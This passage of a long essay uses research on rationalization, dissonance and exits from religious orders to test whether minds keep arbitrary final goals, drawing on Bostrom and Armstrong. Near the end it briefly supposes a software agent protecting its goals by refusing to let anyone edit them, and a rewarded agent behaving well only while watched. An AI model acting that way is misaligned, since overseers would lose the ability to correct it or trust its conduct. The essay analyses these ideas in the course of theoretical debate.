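Participants explained the swapped faces with as much confidence, detail and feeling as the faces they had chosen. Someone who had picked a blonde might say he liked her dark hair. Others mentioned a smile when the woman in the photograph was solemn, so people sometimes gave their reason for the original choice. The researchers called the effect choice blindness. Other researchers have since found it in moral decisions, consumer preferences and reports of symptoms, according to *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*.

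People may also notice the swap and keep quiet about it. Johansson told the British Psychological Society in 2005 that interviews after the experiment had ruled this out. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested this more directly by asking 41 people to choose between photographs on a screen and swapping eight of their choices. The participants objected to 56% of the swaps as they happened. Afterwards they looked at a sheet showing all the pairs and picked out 84% of the swapped ones, including most of those they had not objected to. Their pupils had also widened at swaps they had not mentioned.

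Ten participants never objected. Nine of them said later that they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing pictures they had not chosen. These people had five seconds to look at each picture and eight chances to notice a wrong one, so their behaviour does not show how much Johansson's participants noticed. But it raises a different problem for anyone who interviews devotees. If people will knowingly justify a choice they did not make because a researcher asks them to, a nun may well give an anthropologist a reason she has never considered before.

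Choosing a photograph is also very different from choosing a way of life. The title of *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* indicates that making the choice more personal did not change the effect among young people, but a woman who had chosen a convent would certainly notice if she were given a different life. The experiments show that people can give a confident, detailed reason that did not cause their choice, but not how often this happens with choices that take years to carry out.

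### Giving something up and valuing it more

The psychologist Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance (1957) offers a reason why devotees in particular might rationalize. Festinger thought people feel uncomfortable when their actions do not fit their beliefs and desires. Since they cannot undo what they have done, they often change their beliefs or desires instead. A man who has given up his house and family to join a religious order would then have a strong motive to believe the order is worth the sacrifice.

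Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills tested a mild version of this in *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group* (1959). They recruited 63 women students for a discussion group about sex. Before joining, some had to read obscene words and two explicit passages aloud to a male experimenter, some read milder words, and some read nothing. The researchers then played them all a recording, made as dull as possible, of the group discussing the sexual behaviour of animals. The women rated the discussion on scales from 0 to 15. Their average rating was 12.2 after the severe initiation, 10.2 after the mild one and 10.0 with none.

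The embarrassing passages might have excited the women or raised their hopes for the next meeting. In 1966, Harold Gerard and Grover Mathewson avoided that problem by using electric shocks instead, and again found that a severe initiation made a dull group more attractive. Evidence from real groups is weaker. In *Does hazing actually increase group solidarity?* (2022), Aldo Cimino and Benjamin Thomas followed six sets of recruits through an American fraternity's months-long induction and found little support for the claim that hazing creates solidarity. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary on dissonance research, considers work on hazing and military conscription alongside the laboratory studies.

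A more common test of Festinger's theory asks people to argue for something they oppose. Researchers remind some participants that they are free to refuse and simply instruct the rest. Those who feel free to refuse cannot blame the experimenter for what they wrote, so they should feel more dissonance and move further towards the view they defended. In 1983, Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper found a very large effect of 2.4 standard deviations, but they had only ten students in each group.

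*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Most of those who had to argue against their own view wrote in favour of higher tuition fees. Whether the experimenter had stressed their freedom to refuse made no significant difference to their attitudes afterwards. But their attitudes did differ from those of students who wrote about something neutral.

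This is a serious failure for the usual account of how dissonance works, though it doesn't rule out the theory. Vaidis and colleagues point out that students who write under instruction are also writing something they do not believe, so they may feel some dissonance too. The students may also have persuaded themselves just by thinking up arguments. A novice who spends a year explaining to visitors why silence is good could come to believe it in the same way, whether she entered the convent freely or her parents sent her.

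### The flood that did not come

Festinger's most famous example concerns people who were more like devotees. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), he, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed extraterrestrials sent her messages. Martin predicted a great flood for 21 December 1954 and told her followers that flying saucers would rescue them. The researchers joined the group by posing as believers. According to their book, the group had done little to win converts before the date. When neither the saucers nor the flood came, the members decided that the light they had spread had saved the world, and they began to seek publicity.

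Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, uses the researchers' newly unsealed notes to argue that the central claims of *When Prophecy Fails* are false. Martin and her followers had been looking for converts for months before the prophecy failed. They sent letters to magazines, planned a book and tried hard to persuade teenagers who visited. Afterwards, Martin recanted and the group soon broke up. Kelly also shows that *When Prophecy Fails* treats similar events differently. In early December, Martin spent more than an hour explaining her beliefs to a cemetery-plot salesman, and the book makes little of it. But when she gave an airman a similar lecture on 18 December, the book presents it as an example of the group's efforts to convert people.

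The researchers also influenced what they were studying. The group treated Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. On the night of the expected rescue, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. Charles Laughead, a doctor who had just lost his job for promoting her teachings, followed him. Riecken said he was struggling with his faith and asked for help. Laughead replied that he had given up just about everything and said, "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken then went back inside and announced that his doubts had gone. Martin cheered up and wrote the message saying the flood had been called off.

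Laughead's remark may be weaker evidence of dissonance than it sounds. He did connect his belief with what he had sacrificed for it, but he was trying to encourage a man who had begged him for reassurance. He was also explaining why he could not stop believing, and his sacrifices cannot explain why he started.

Kelly's evidence is strong on what the group did before the prophecy failed, because it comes from people who wanted to show the opposite. It does not settle Festinger's wider theory, which depends on the experiments. Nor does it show that the members gave up everything they had believed. Martin later called herself Sister Thedra and went on relaying messages from space for decades. Since she kept her calling after giving up the flood prediction, the flood was probably never her main reason for it.

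### Whether ability protects against rationalization

We could trust the reasons abler devotees give for their vocation more if abler people were less prone to rationalize, but we would have less reason to trust an eloquent account if they were only better at rationalizing.

Dan Kahan and colleagues found signs of the second possibility in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2013). They gave 1,111 American adults a small table of results from an invented trial of a skin cream. Of the patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who did not, 107 got better and 21 got worse. More patients recovered with the cream than without it, but the recovery rate was 75% with the cream and 84% without it. People who were good with numbers were more likely to notice that the rate was lower with the cream.

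Other participants saw the same figures in a table about whether banning concealed handguns reduced crime. People were more likely to get the answer right when it suited their politics, by 25 percentage points among the less numerate and 45 points among the more numerate. The more numerate participants seemed to use their skill mainly when they disliked the obvious answer.

The finding has not held up well. Emil Persson and colleagues did not reproduce it in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021). In *Motivated reasoning when assessing the effects of refugee intake*, Therese Lind and colleagues gave 1,015 Swedish adults similar tables about refugees and crime. People did better when the answer fit their outlook, but the more numerate showed less of this bias.

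In *Natural myside bias is independent of cognitive ability* (2007), Keith Stanovich and Richard West asked more than 1,400 students to judge claims related to their own lives, such as that religious people are more honest. Religious students agreed with that claim more than other students did. Across eight comparisons, Stanovich and West found very little evidence that students with higher cognitive ability were less one-sided. David Perkins and colleagues had earlier asked people to list arguments on public questions. Those with higher IQs thought of more arguments for their own side but hardly any more for the other.

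Ability does not seem to do much to keep people from finding their reasons after the commitment, though it may not make them much more likely to do so either. A Tibetan monk who has debated for twenty years can probably give better reasons for being a monk than he could as a boy, but his skill in debate does not show that any of those reasons brought him to the monastery.

### Cushman's useful fiction

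In *Rationalization is rational* (2020), the psychologist Fiery Cushman argues that people can benefit from making up reasons for their behaviour. Much of what people do comes from instinct, habit or social norms rather than reasoning, and these influences often contain useful information. For example, many women in Fiji avoid certain kinds of seafood during pregnancy because they are taboo. Most of the forbidden species are toxic, but the women do not know exactly which or why. A woman might explain her behaviour by deciding that the seafood is dangerous. This belief did not cause her behaviour, but it is mostly true, and it gives her a reason not to feed the seafood to her baby.

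Cushman describes rationalization as ordinary planning in reverse. A planner starts with beliefs and desires and works out what to do. A rationalizer starts with something she has done, works out which beliefs and desires would have made it sensible, and then adopts them. This can resemble an inference by Bayes' rule:

P(beliefs and desires | action) ∝ P(action | beliefs and desires) × P(beliefs and desires)

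The first term on the right is how likely the action would be if the person had those beliefs and desires. The second is how plausible those beliefs and desires were to begin with. Someone who flinches from a snake could explain the flinch by supposing that snakes bite or that they shoot crossbows. Either would be a good reason to flinch, but she already knows that animals cannot use crossbows.

The second term matters a great deal for devotees. If people reason as Cushman suggests, the Jain novice who simply loves to sweep will come to believe that she does it out of compassion, as her teachers say, rather than just repeating their words. The process therefore favours reasons that fit the community's values, and it will tend to hide arbitrary ends both from visitors and from the people who have them.

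It may also get rid of those ends. On this theory, people then act on the desires they have invented. A novice who has come to care about insects may start looking where she puts her feet when she has no broom. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people who mistakenly rejected an outcome they wanted changed their preferences afterwards. Apparently, actions that do not express a desire can still affect what people later want.

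Tom Stafford objects in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated* (2020) that such changes are too small to support Cushman's claims. He re-examined some of the best-known experiments. In one, researchers tricked people into thinking they had unconsciously chosen one holiday destination over another, and people's ratings moved towards the supposed choice by about 1% of the scale. In another, Festinger and a colleague paid students a dollar to tell someone that a tedious task was fun. These students rated the task about 13% of the scale higher than others did. Stafford adds that measurements taken at only one time cannot show whether the effect lasts.

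This is a good reason not to assume that devotees invented their reasons. But it doesn't rule that out, because a novice explains herself to teachers, visitors and relatives hundreds of times, and nobody has measured how that affects her over twenty years. Cushman also expects invented reasons to be useful only because habits and norms usually are, having been shaped by evolution and trial and error. That may be true of avoiding poisonous fish, but it isn't obviously true of painting numbers.

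### When a means becomes an end

People may also continue a pursuit without finding any new reason for it. Gordon Allport's *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937) calls this functional autonomy. One of its examples is a sailor who first went to sea to earn a living and is now a rich banker, but still longs for the sea. Another is a musician who first practised hard because someone insulted his playing. Such insults no longer affect him, and he loves his instrument more than anything. In both cases the original motive explains how the desire began but no longer sustains it. Allport compares that motive to the seed of a tree, which does not feed the tree once it has grown.

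William McDougall, another psychologist, had objected to an earlier version of this idea by asking why, if repeated activities turn into motives, people do not develop a passion for walking or getting dressed. Allport answered that a skill drives people only while it is imperfect. A learner longs to drive a car, but an experienced driver just wants to get to work. He thought art, science and religion can hold someone's interest for life because nobody perfects them. This explanation would also fit Opałka, who could not run out of numbers, and Shields, who fell behind with his diary whenever he did anything else.

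Allport supported his answer with experiments in which people tended to return to interrupted tasks and remembered them better than finished ones. *Interruption, recall and resumption* (2025), a meta-analysis by Romain Ghibellini and Beat Meier, confirmed the tendency to return but found no general advantage in memory. His everyday examples are weaker evidence, because the banker may have found something new to like about the sea.

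If Allport is right, functional autonomy gives some support to step 2 of the argument from devotees, the claim that devotees want their ends for their own sake. It could also replace Armstrong's gunman, because any job that takes a long time to master might become a final goal.

### One copyist, explained twice

A man might take a job copying scripture at a monastery because he needs the wages. Thirty years later, he might have a pension and no longer be paid to copy, but still sit down at his desk every morning at six.

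On Allport's account, the copying has become an end in itself. The man's letters are still not quite even, and he wants to get them right. If someone asks him why he copies, he may say that he just likes it. On Cushman's account, he notices that he copies every morning and looks for beliefs and desires that would explain this. Money no longer explains it, but reverence for the text would, and the monks have been telling him for thirty years that the text is holy. He decides that he copies to honour God, and from then on he really does want to honour God.

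Suppose the monastery now buys a printing press. If the man simply wants to copy, he will ignore it, but if he wants more people to read the holy text, he should be glad of it and might offer to correct the proofs. The test is less clear if he has come to see copying by hand as a form of prayer, because he would then also have a reason to carry on. In that case he should be willing to copy a prayer book instead, whereas a man who cares only about his lettering would be just as happy with a cookery book.

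Both processes could happen in the same person. He might first come to want the copying for its own sake, and only later find a reason that connects it to something larger. His goal would then have been arbitrary for a time, perhaps for years, even though he was fully able to manage his ink and his pension. Someone would have to ask him during those years to learn whether this happens.

### Catching the reason before the commitment

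Asking a devotee afterwards why he took his vows would not be enough to show whether his reasons came first, because people remember their past views as closer to their present ones than they were. In *Stability and Change in Political Attitudes* (1986), Gregory Markus compared the opinions that Americans gave in 1973 with how the same people remembered those opinions in 1982. Their memories were closer to their 1982 opinions than to the ones they had given in 1973. Devotees could misremember their reasons in the same way.

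Accounts from before entry are much better evidence. Researchers could compare documents like the Nun Study's autobiographies with interviews decades later. If a nun says at seventy that she entered to serve the poor, but her autobiography mentions only a favourite teacher, she may have found that reason later. The comparison is imperfect because a young woman writing for her superiors may leave out what they would not like to read. She may also have decided to enter at twelve and found her reasons by twenty, before she wrote the autobiography.

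It would be better to question a whole class of girls at a convent school before any of them had decided whether to become nuns, and again years later. If wanting to serve the poor leads women to become nuns, the girls who mention it at the start should enter more often than classmates with similar families and the same teachers. If the future nuns mention it no more often than their classmates at fifteen, but nearly all of them mention it at forty, most of them probably found that reason in the convent. Researchers could also watch what happens when a convent closes its mission to the poor. A nun who is there to serve the poor should look for another way to do it, even if that means leaving. If she stays, and a year later explains just as confidently that she came for the silence, serving the poor probably wasn't what kept her there.

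## How long commitments last and what keeps them in place

A nun who stays in her convent after it closes its mission to the poor may have found a new reason to stay, or she may have nowhere else to go. The stability claim is that an agent can keep the same final goal as it learns and reflects more. Her staying supports that claim only if she could have left. Catholic orders in the United States since the 1960s come fairly close to a test, because leaving became much easier within a few years and the orders counted the people who left.

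### Exits from Catholic orders

The United States had 178,740 Catholic sisters in 1965 and 33,135 in 2025, according to Jersey Catholic's *Despite declines, Catholic sisters committed to Church's mission*. Over roughly the same period, the number of religious brothers fell from 12,096 to 3,290, according to Faith Survey. These totals are poor evidence of how stable commitments are, because they fall when members die as well as when they leave. Unusually many women entered religious life in the first half of the twentieth century, and far fewer did so later.

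Yearly exit rates are more useful. *Changes in U. S. Jesuit Membership, 1958-1975* (Becker, Orsy and colleagues, 1977) gives them for sisters and for the Jesuits, Ignatius of Loyola's order.

| Group | Start of the series | Peak | End of the series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sisters | 0.82% (1965) | 3.36% (1970) | 1.94% (1972) |
| Jesuit priests | 0.05% (1958) | 1.93% (1970) | 1.04% (1975) |
| Jesuits under vows, training for the priesthood | 3.0% (1958) | 8.9% (1968) | 8.3% (1975) |
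| Jesuit novices | 14.9% (1958) | 24.4% (1968) | 21.2% (1975) |

Between 1965 and 1972, almost 20,000 sisters left orders that had about 129,000 members at the start. A sister who faced the average risk of leaving each year would have had about an 84% chance of still being in her order at the end.

Those were the years after the Second Vatican Council (1962–65), which told religious orders to rethink how they lived. In *Out of the Cloister*, Ebaugh describes orders that changed within a few years from "total institutions", which controlled every part of a nun's day, to something more like voluntary associations. Many nuns began to wear ordinary clothes, choose their own jobs and handle some of their own money. Most nuns still stayed, which is fairly good evidence for the stability claim, but it would be better evidence if they had all been equally free to leave. A sixty-year-old sister with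 no savings or pension had much less choice than a thirty-year-old with a teaching certificate.

If reflection gradually wore commitments down, priests who left should tend to do so after a similar number of years. Among the New England Jesuits who left, most of those ordained in 1961–65 did so six to ten years later, but most of those ordained in 1966–70 did so within five, so the two groups were leaving at about the same time. Becker and colleagues suggest that the period mattered more than how long a man had been a priest. New ideas in philosophy, psychology and theology had weakened old certainties and made other ways of living seem possible.

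Some men left even after long service. Of the men who joined the New England province in 1943, 23 became priests, and 11 of those had left by the end of 1975. The first left in 1961, after 18 years in the order, and the last in 1974.

One episode fits the claim that reflection unsettles narrow goals. In 1967 the American Jesuits held a conference in Santa Clara on the development of the Jesuit priest. Four of the 12 men on its planning committee soon left the order, and so did eight of the 40 participants within a few years. Overall, about 550 American Jesuit priests left between 1967 and 1975, or about 12% of the number at the start. So the men whose superiors had asked them to think hardest about Jesuit life left more often than the rest. But the numbers are small, and the superiors may have chosen men who were already restless. Becker and colleagues also note that the 80% of participants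 who remained shared many of the leavers' views.

Recent entrants to American religious orders who leave usually do so early. The National Religious Vocation Conference's *Religious Life Today* estimates that about 12,145 people have entered since 2003 and that roughly 31% "remained through final vows". Departures were most common during candidacy, the first stage, and next most common during the novitiate.

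The 31% figure is doubtful. The same page gives about 400 entrants and 200 final professions a year, which would suggest that half of entrants stay. Gautier and Do (2020), in *NRVC Studies Executive Summaries*, identified about 1,000 people who had taken final vows in the previous 15 years and at least 2,471 who were still in training, though a third of the orders did not reply. Together they make up about 29% of 12,145, so the 31% probably includes people who had not yet taken final vows. The National Religious Vocation Conference has identified 320 people who entered in 2025, but it will be years before anyone knows how many of them stay.

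People who leave during training are still discerning whether they have a vocation, so their leaving is not much evidence of an unstable goal. Pope Francis made a similar distinction in a speech reported by Vatican Radio (2017). He accepted that some people leave for good reasons, because they discover they have no vocation, but he asked "What happened?" about those who leave years after their final vows.

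Few members of Catholic religious orders leave in any given year. The Vatican released 13,123 men and women from their vows between 2008 and 2012, or about 2,625 a year, according to Patheos' *Vatican says more than 2,600 religious leave their orders every year* (2016). The orders had roughly 900,000 members worldwide at the time, so about 0.3% left this way each year. The Irish Catholic's *Religious life sheds 3,000 each year* gives a slightly higher figure and reports that most of those who left were young.

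### Buddhist and Jain orders

Leaving a Buddhist order is much easier. In the Theravada tradition, the main form of Buddhism in Sri Lanka, Burma and Thailand, a monk can disrobe by saying that he is giving up the training, as long as someone hears and understands him. Many Thai men ordain only for the three months of the rainy season, often to earn merit for their parents, and then go home. These men have finished what they set out to do, so counting them as leavers would make Thai monks seem far more fickle than they are.

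Monks also move around, which makes it hard to tell how many have left the order. In *Dynamic Life of a Principal Monastery*, Gothóni describes a Sri Lankan monastery where he did fieldwork in 1974–75. The chief monk told him that about 65 monks lived there, but he could count only 42. The others were studying at the university, running monasteries elsewhere or had just disrobed. So at most about a third of the 65 had left the order, and probably far fewer.

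Leaving seems to be rarer among Jain nuns and monks, though good counts are hard to find. Much of the selection happens before they take their vows. HereNow4U's *Ascetic Life Of Women In The Jain Tradition* (2013), an insider's account of the Terapanth, describes parents who take a daughter shopping and to the cinema to change her mind, sometimes for several years. If she persists, the head of the order interviews her and may let her enrol at a training school. She spends about a year there as a beginner, then studies at a more advanced level until her education is complete and her family is ready to let her go. The head of the order then decides whether to initiate her.

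More than 700 of the school's students have taken vows, according to HereNow4U, which gives no figure for those who enrolled and went home. In *Svasti*, Balbir mentions a comparison between the leaders of Jain orders and farmers who want to keep only clean grain. If the leaders screen candidates well, few nuns will leave later even if most people's goals are unstable, because the order will have turned away the women who would have changed their minds.

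### How commitment fades

Cassian described how monks lose their commitment. One book of his *Institutes*, written at about the same time as the *Conferences*, is about acedia, a weariness that makes a monk hate his cell. It tends to come around midday, when he is hungry. He keeps going outside to see whether anyone is coming to visit him, and he looks at the sun, which hardly seems to move. He thinks of distant monasteries where he would make more progress. Then he thinks he ought to be visiting the sick, or helping some devout woman whose family neglects her, instead of sitting uselessly in his cell.

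Those would be good reasons to leave, but Cassian thinks the monk came up with them because he is bored. If so, people can rationalize leaving as well as staying, and a researcher who asked the monk why he had left would hear about the sick, not about his boredom. Cassian wanted monks to stay, so he had a motive to treat even a good reason for leaving as a temptation. Even so, the monk he describes has lost interest in what he does all day but may still want what it is for.

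Cassian recommends work as a cure. He tells of a hermit named Paul who lived so far from any town that transporting his work would have cost more than anyone would have paid for it. Paul still gathered palm leaves and worked on them every day. When a year's work had filled his cave, he burned it all and started again. According to Cassian, he did this to steady his thoughts and stay in his cell. The work was a means of protecting another goal, though a traveller might have taken Paul for a real-life version of Bostrom's sand-counter.

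Ebaugh, a sociologist who had been a nun herself, made the best-known modern study of how people leave. For *Becoming an Ex* (1988) she drew on 185 interviews with people who had given up an important role, including former nuns, doctors and convicts, and people who had divorced. She found that they usually went through four stages:

1. They have first doubts about something they used to take for granted, perhaps because the organisation has changed, they are exhausted or a friend has left.
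2. They look for alternatives and compare them with the life they have.
3. They reach a turning point, sometimes a minor event that proves to be the last straw, and tell other people that they are going.
4. They create a new identity as a former nun or doctor, while some people still treat them as if they had never left.

Intelligence, in Bostrom's sense, matters most in the second stage. A nun who is thinking of leaving has to predict what she could earn, where she would live and whether she would be lonely. She may need to plan well to leave, even if planning had nothing to do with why she began to doubt.

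Ebaugh interviewed people who had already left, when they had good reason to remember their doubts as serious. Her stages also cannot show how many people have doubts, consider the alternatives and stay. If nearly all former nuns remember doubting, but so do nearly all nuns of the same age who stayed, something other than doubt must explain why some left.

### Whether leavers changed their ends

The stability claim applies only to final goals. Bostrom expects an intelligent agent to change its instrumental goals routinely as it learns more, so a nun who leaves her order because she has found a better way to serve God is behaving as he would predict.

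Some people leave a religious order but keep the goal they joined it to pursue. Sixty-eight men joined the Jesuits' Missouri province in 1926, and 51 of them became priests. One of the 51 later left the priesthood, and two became diocesan priests, who work under a bishop instead of belonging to an order. Those two presumably still wanted to serve God as priests but no longer thought the Jesuits were the best place to do it.

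According to Patheos, the Vatican office in charge of religious orders cited disagreement with the Church's sexual teaching and its refusal to ordain women as a leading reason people leave the orders. These are disagreements about what God wants, so someone who leaves because of them may want to do God's will as much as ever. A nun who has stopped believing in God is harder to classify, because she may still wish there were a God to serve.

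Many Jesuits left to marry. Becker and colleagues mention that in two successive cases at Georgetown University, a chairman of the board of trustees married a secretary. A priest who does this may have wanted companionship all his life and accepted going without it until he met someone he loved. His final goals would then be the same, but his circumstances would have changed which ones he acted on. Or he may never have wanted to marry until he met her. Even he may not know which happened.

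What people do after they leave is better evidence of their goals than the reasons they give. If a sister says she left because her order no longer did much for the poor, but stops working for the poor as soon as she has a salary and a flat, then either she wanted something else all along or her goals have changed.

If intelligence undermined narrow ends, we would also expect abler members to leave more often. But when the Jesuits' New Orleans province compared its members with and without advanced degrees between 1949 and 1968, it found no difference in how often they left. Many American Jesuits had believed that abler members were leaving more often, especially men with doctorates in secular subjects. Becker and colleagues suggest that people may have noticed the departures of men with advanced degrees more.

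Ebaugh and Ritterband (1978), in *Education and the Exodus from Convents*, found that women with different levels of education tended to leave different kinds of orders, so education may not have the same effect in every order. The economist John Murray studied a nineteenth-century Ohio village of Shakers, a celibate Christian sect, and found that literate members were more likely to leave. But literacy also made it easier to find work elsewhere. Researchers would need to compare people with equally good prospects outside to tell whether the abler ones stopped wanting the life or just had better alternatives.

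### What keeps people in

Religious orders use probation, enclosure and obedience to keep their members, rather than relying on enthusiasm. Long probation weeds out many of those who would have left anyway. Enclosure, which in the strictest convents means that nuns hardly ever go outside, keeps alternatives out of sight. Obedience gives a superior a say in which alternatives a member can explore. For example, Gothóni's main informant, a 24-year-old monk he calls Ananda, had a first-class degree and wanted to continue his studies, but his chief monk was reluctant to let him leave the monastery again.

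A shared routine also helps. The young women training to be Terapanth nuns get up at four in the morning, and none of them has to decide alone whether praying is still worth it. They have no bank accounts or phones of their own, and go out only in pairs or groups. They visit their families only in the summer break and briefly on special occasions. After initiation they give up money altogether. A nun who wanted to leave would have to start with nothing, and a companion would probably notice her leaving.

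The sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter tried to find out which arrangements hold a community together. In *Commitment and Community* (1972), she compared 30 American utopian communities founded between 1780 and 1860. She counted a community as successful if it lasted for at least 25 years, and nine of them did, including the Shakers, the Harmony Society and Oneida. The other 21 included Brook Farm, a Massachusetts commune popular with writers, which lasted about six years. Kanter described six "commitment mechanisms", which the successful communities generally used more:

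| Mechanism | What members did | How it could keep them there |
|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice | Gave up sex, alcohol or other pleasures | The life seems more valuable because it cost so much |
| Investment | Handed over their property and labour | Leaving means losing them |
| Renunciation | Loosened ties with outsiders, and sometimes with spouses and children | Fewer people draw them away |
| Communion | Shared work, meals and rituals | They become attached to the group |
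| Mortification | Confessed faults and accepted criticism | They judge themselves by the group's standards |
| Transcendence | Submitted to a leader or doctrine that inspired awe | The group's demands seem to have a higher authority |

In 1818 the Harmony Society burned the book that recorded what each family had contributed. This made everyone more equal and made it harder for a family to ask for its property back. Investment of this kind can keep people in a community after they have stopped wanting to be there. Communion, or attachment to the other members, can give them something new to want. A Harmonist who joined to prepare for the Second Coming might stay because he loved the people he worked with.

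In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (2003), Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler studied 83 nineteenth-century American communes and counted the demanding requirements each one imposed, such as giving up meat or following rules about dress. They proposed that accepting such requirements signals shared belief, since someone without that belief would hardly give up meat just for free lodging. Members who accept the rules can therefore trust one another. Religious communes with more requirements lasted longer, but in secular communes the number of requirements made no clear difference. Effort justification, the tendency to value something more after suffering for it, should have worked in both kinds of commune, so hardship alone does not seem to keep a group together.

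In these studies, longevity could be a cause of the long list of requirements as well as an effect, because a commune that lasted eighty years had more time to adopt rules, and visitors had more time to write them down, than one that collapsed after two. John R. Hall reanalysed Kanter's communities in 1988 and argued that different types of group hold their members in different ways. The historian Donald Pitzer objects to treating longevity as success, since some movements, such as the Mormons, gave up communal living and then flourished.

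The main difficulty for the stability claim is that a commune can outlast the commitment of nearly everyone who joins it. If it loses a tenth of its members every year and replaces them, it will survive as well as one that nobody leaves. Both studies measured how long groups lasted, which is at best indirect evidence of how long people's goals last.

Research on Catholic orders has a similar limitation. A 1993 survey by the sociologist Roger Finke, reported by Purdue News, compared orders that had relaxed their requirements after the Second Vatican Council with orders that had not. The relaxed orders had 41 new members for every 1,000 in final vows, and the others had 95. This is evidence about who joins, and strict orders may attract people who like strictness. Stark and Finke, in *Catholic religious vocations*, argue that the Council greatly reduced the rewards of religious life but not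 its burdens, such as celibacy and obedience. Some requirements, such as living with thirty other nuns, are probably both a burden and a reward.

### Vows and goal-content integrity

Bostrom calls an agent's interest in keeping its final goals unchanged "goal-content integrity." Gandhi acts on this interest in the thought experiment where he refuses a pill that would make him want to murder people.

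A vow looks like a human way of protecting a goal from later changes of mind. A woman of 25 who wants to give her life to God can foresee that she may want something else at 40. So she promises in public to stay, gives up her property and moves in with people who share her aim. Each step makes her less likely to abandon that life later. If she takes these steps deliberately, she is using her intelligence to protect her goal, as Bostrom would expect.

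A software agent might be able to protect its goals directly by refusing to let anyone edit them, but a nun can only change her surroundings and her reasons for staying. Even if she makes it difficult and shameful to leave, she can't guarantee that she will still want to stay. People would hardly need lifelong vows if their goals were as stable as a well-protected machine's might be. These vows are therefore evidence that people want to keep their goals and have often seen others lose theirs.

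Vows also help people trust one another, which is why Bostrom's agent might come to value promise-keeping for its own sake. A convent that promises to feed and nurse a woman until she dies has good reason to want her promise in return. The other nuns cannot inspect her goals and have to judge them by what she gives up, so the sacrifices a convent requires could be useful signals.

A woman who takes this promise seriously may keep it after she has stopped wanting anything else about the life. She would get up at the same hour and say the same prayers, but now she would do it to keep her word. Anyone who watched her for forty years would see no change in her behavior, even though her final goal had changed halfway through.

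Bostrom suggests that people may let their goals drift because they do not know exactly what those goals are. That seems plausible for novices. A young man who enters a monastery to find God may learn after ten years that he mostly wanted to live with other people who were serious about something. It would be hard to say whether his goal had changed or whether he had only found out what it was.

### Who is left after thirty years

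Even a low exit rate shrinks a group considerably over a lifetime. If 2% of members leave each year, about 55% (0.98³⁰) of the original group remain after 30 years. The table shows the same calculation, which ignores deaths, for other rates.

| Share who leave each year | Remaining after 10 years | Remaining after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11% (the average for American Jesuit priests in 1958–62) | 99% | 97% |
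| 1% | 90% | 74% |
| 2% (slightly above the Jesuit priests' peak in 1970) | 82% | 55% |
| 3.36% (the sisters' peak in 1970) | 71% | 36% |

An anthropologist who interviews the elders of a monastery with a 2% exit rate therefore misses almost half of the people who entered with them. Even if all the elders say their commitment never wavered, this does not show that commitments rarely waver, because the people whose commitment failed have left and were not interviewed.

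Leaving out the people who quit can also make it look as if goals have changed when they have not. Suppose that 100 women enter a convent, 50 to serve God and 50 for a quiet life, and that none of them ever changes her mind about what she wants. If 1% of the first group and 4% of the second leave each year, about 37 of the women who wanted to serve God would remain after 30 years, and about 15 of those who wanted quiet. About 72% of the older nuns would then be there to serve God, compared with 50% of the novices. A visitor could easily conclude that convent life leads women who wanted quiet to want to serve God instead, although the difference comes only from who left.

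The exit rate in this convent would also fall, from 2.5% in the first year to about 1.9% after 30 years, because the women most likely to leave would already have gone. The nuns would seem to become more committed with age, though none of them had.

Surveys of devotees often leave out people who quit. The members of the Terapanth who described their motives for renouncing had been in the order for about three decades on average. Gautier and Do surveyed 1,933 people who had entered American orders since 2003 and stayed, and 86% said that a desire for a deeper relationship with God had attracted them "very much". People who left after six months might have given the same answer, or they might have said that they were lonely.

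Following everyone who enters in a given year avoids the problem, and some Jesuit provinces kept records that make this possible. Of the 57 men who joined the Maryland–New York province in 1926, 40 became priests and either were still in the order in 1976 or had died in it. Of the 39 who joined in Maryland in 1960, only 11 had become priests and stayed. The records show how many men left and at what stage of training, but not what each man wanted when he arrived.

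## What human lives can and cannot show about machine minds

Diaries, interviews and exit records are evidence about human beings. The argument from devotees extends to machines only through its sixth step, the claim that someone could build a machine to want whatever a human being can want. Without that step, even a brilliant person with a completely arbitrary final end would show only what people can be like.

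### Armstrong's step from people to machines

Armstrong calls the step "a reasonable assumption". It is easiest to defend for whole brain emulation, in which engineers would make a working digital copy of one person's brain. If the copy thought as that person does, it would presumably want the same things. Bostrom agrees that a copy might inherit the person's motives, but warns that the copying, or later improvements to the copy, could corrupt them.

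Armstrong has less evidence for other kinds of AI. He points out that evolution has produced human goals, so an artificial version of evolution could produce them again. He also expects engineers to imitate the human mind, because it is the only general intelligence they know, and to start with human goals, because they understand those best. This is plausible for a firefighter's wish to save lives, but less so for the odder people on his list, such as a man who eats parts of himself, because hardly anyone understands their motives well enough to program them.

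Armstrong then tries to go beyond the goals people have had by suggesting that engineers could push a goal to an extreme, for example by rewarding a saint for "ever-more saintly behaviour". He assumes that this would change what the saint wants. A saint rewarded for every coin he gave away might come to care more about the poor, but he might also come to care about the reward, or give more only while someone was counting.

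He says he is unsure about replacing "saving lives" with "paperclips" in the mind of a charity worker. He also suggests flipping a few bits of an AI's program at random, which would give it new goals but probably make it less intelligent. He concedes that engineers would undo some of the change when they restored its intelligence. So of these arguments, only the emulation argument puts a strange human goal into a machine without a further assumption about how training or surgery would work, and it covers only goals that some person has actually had.

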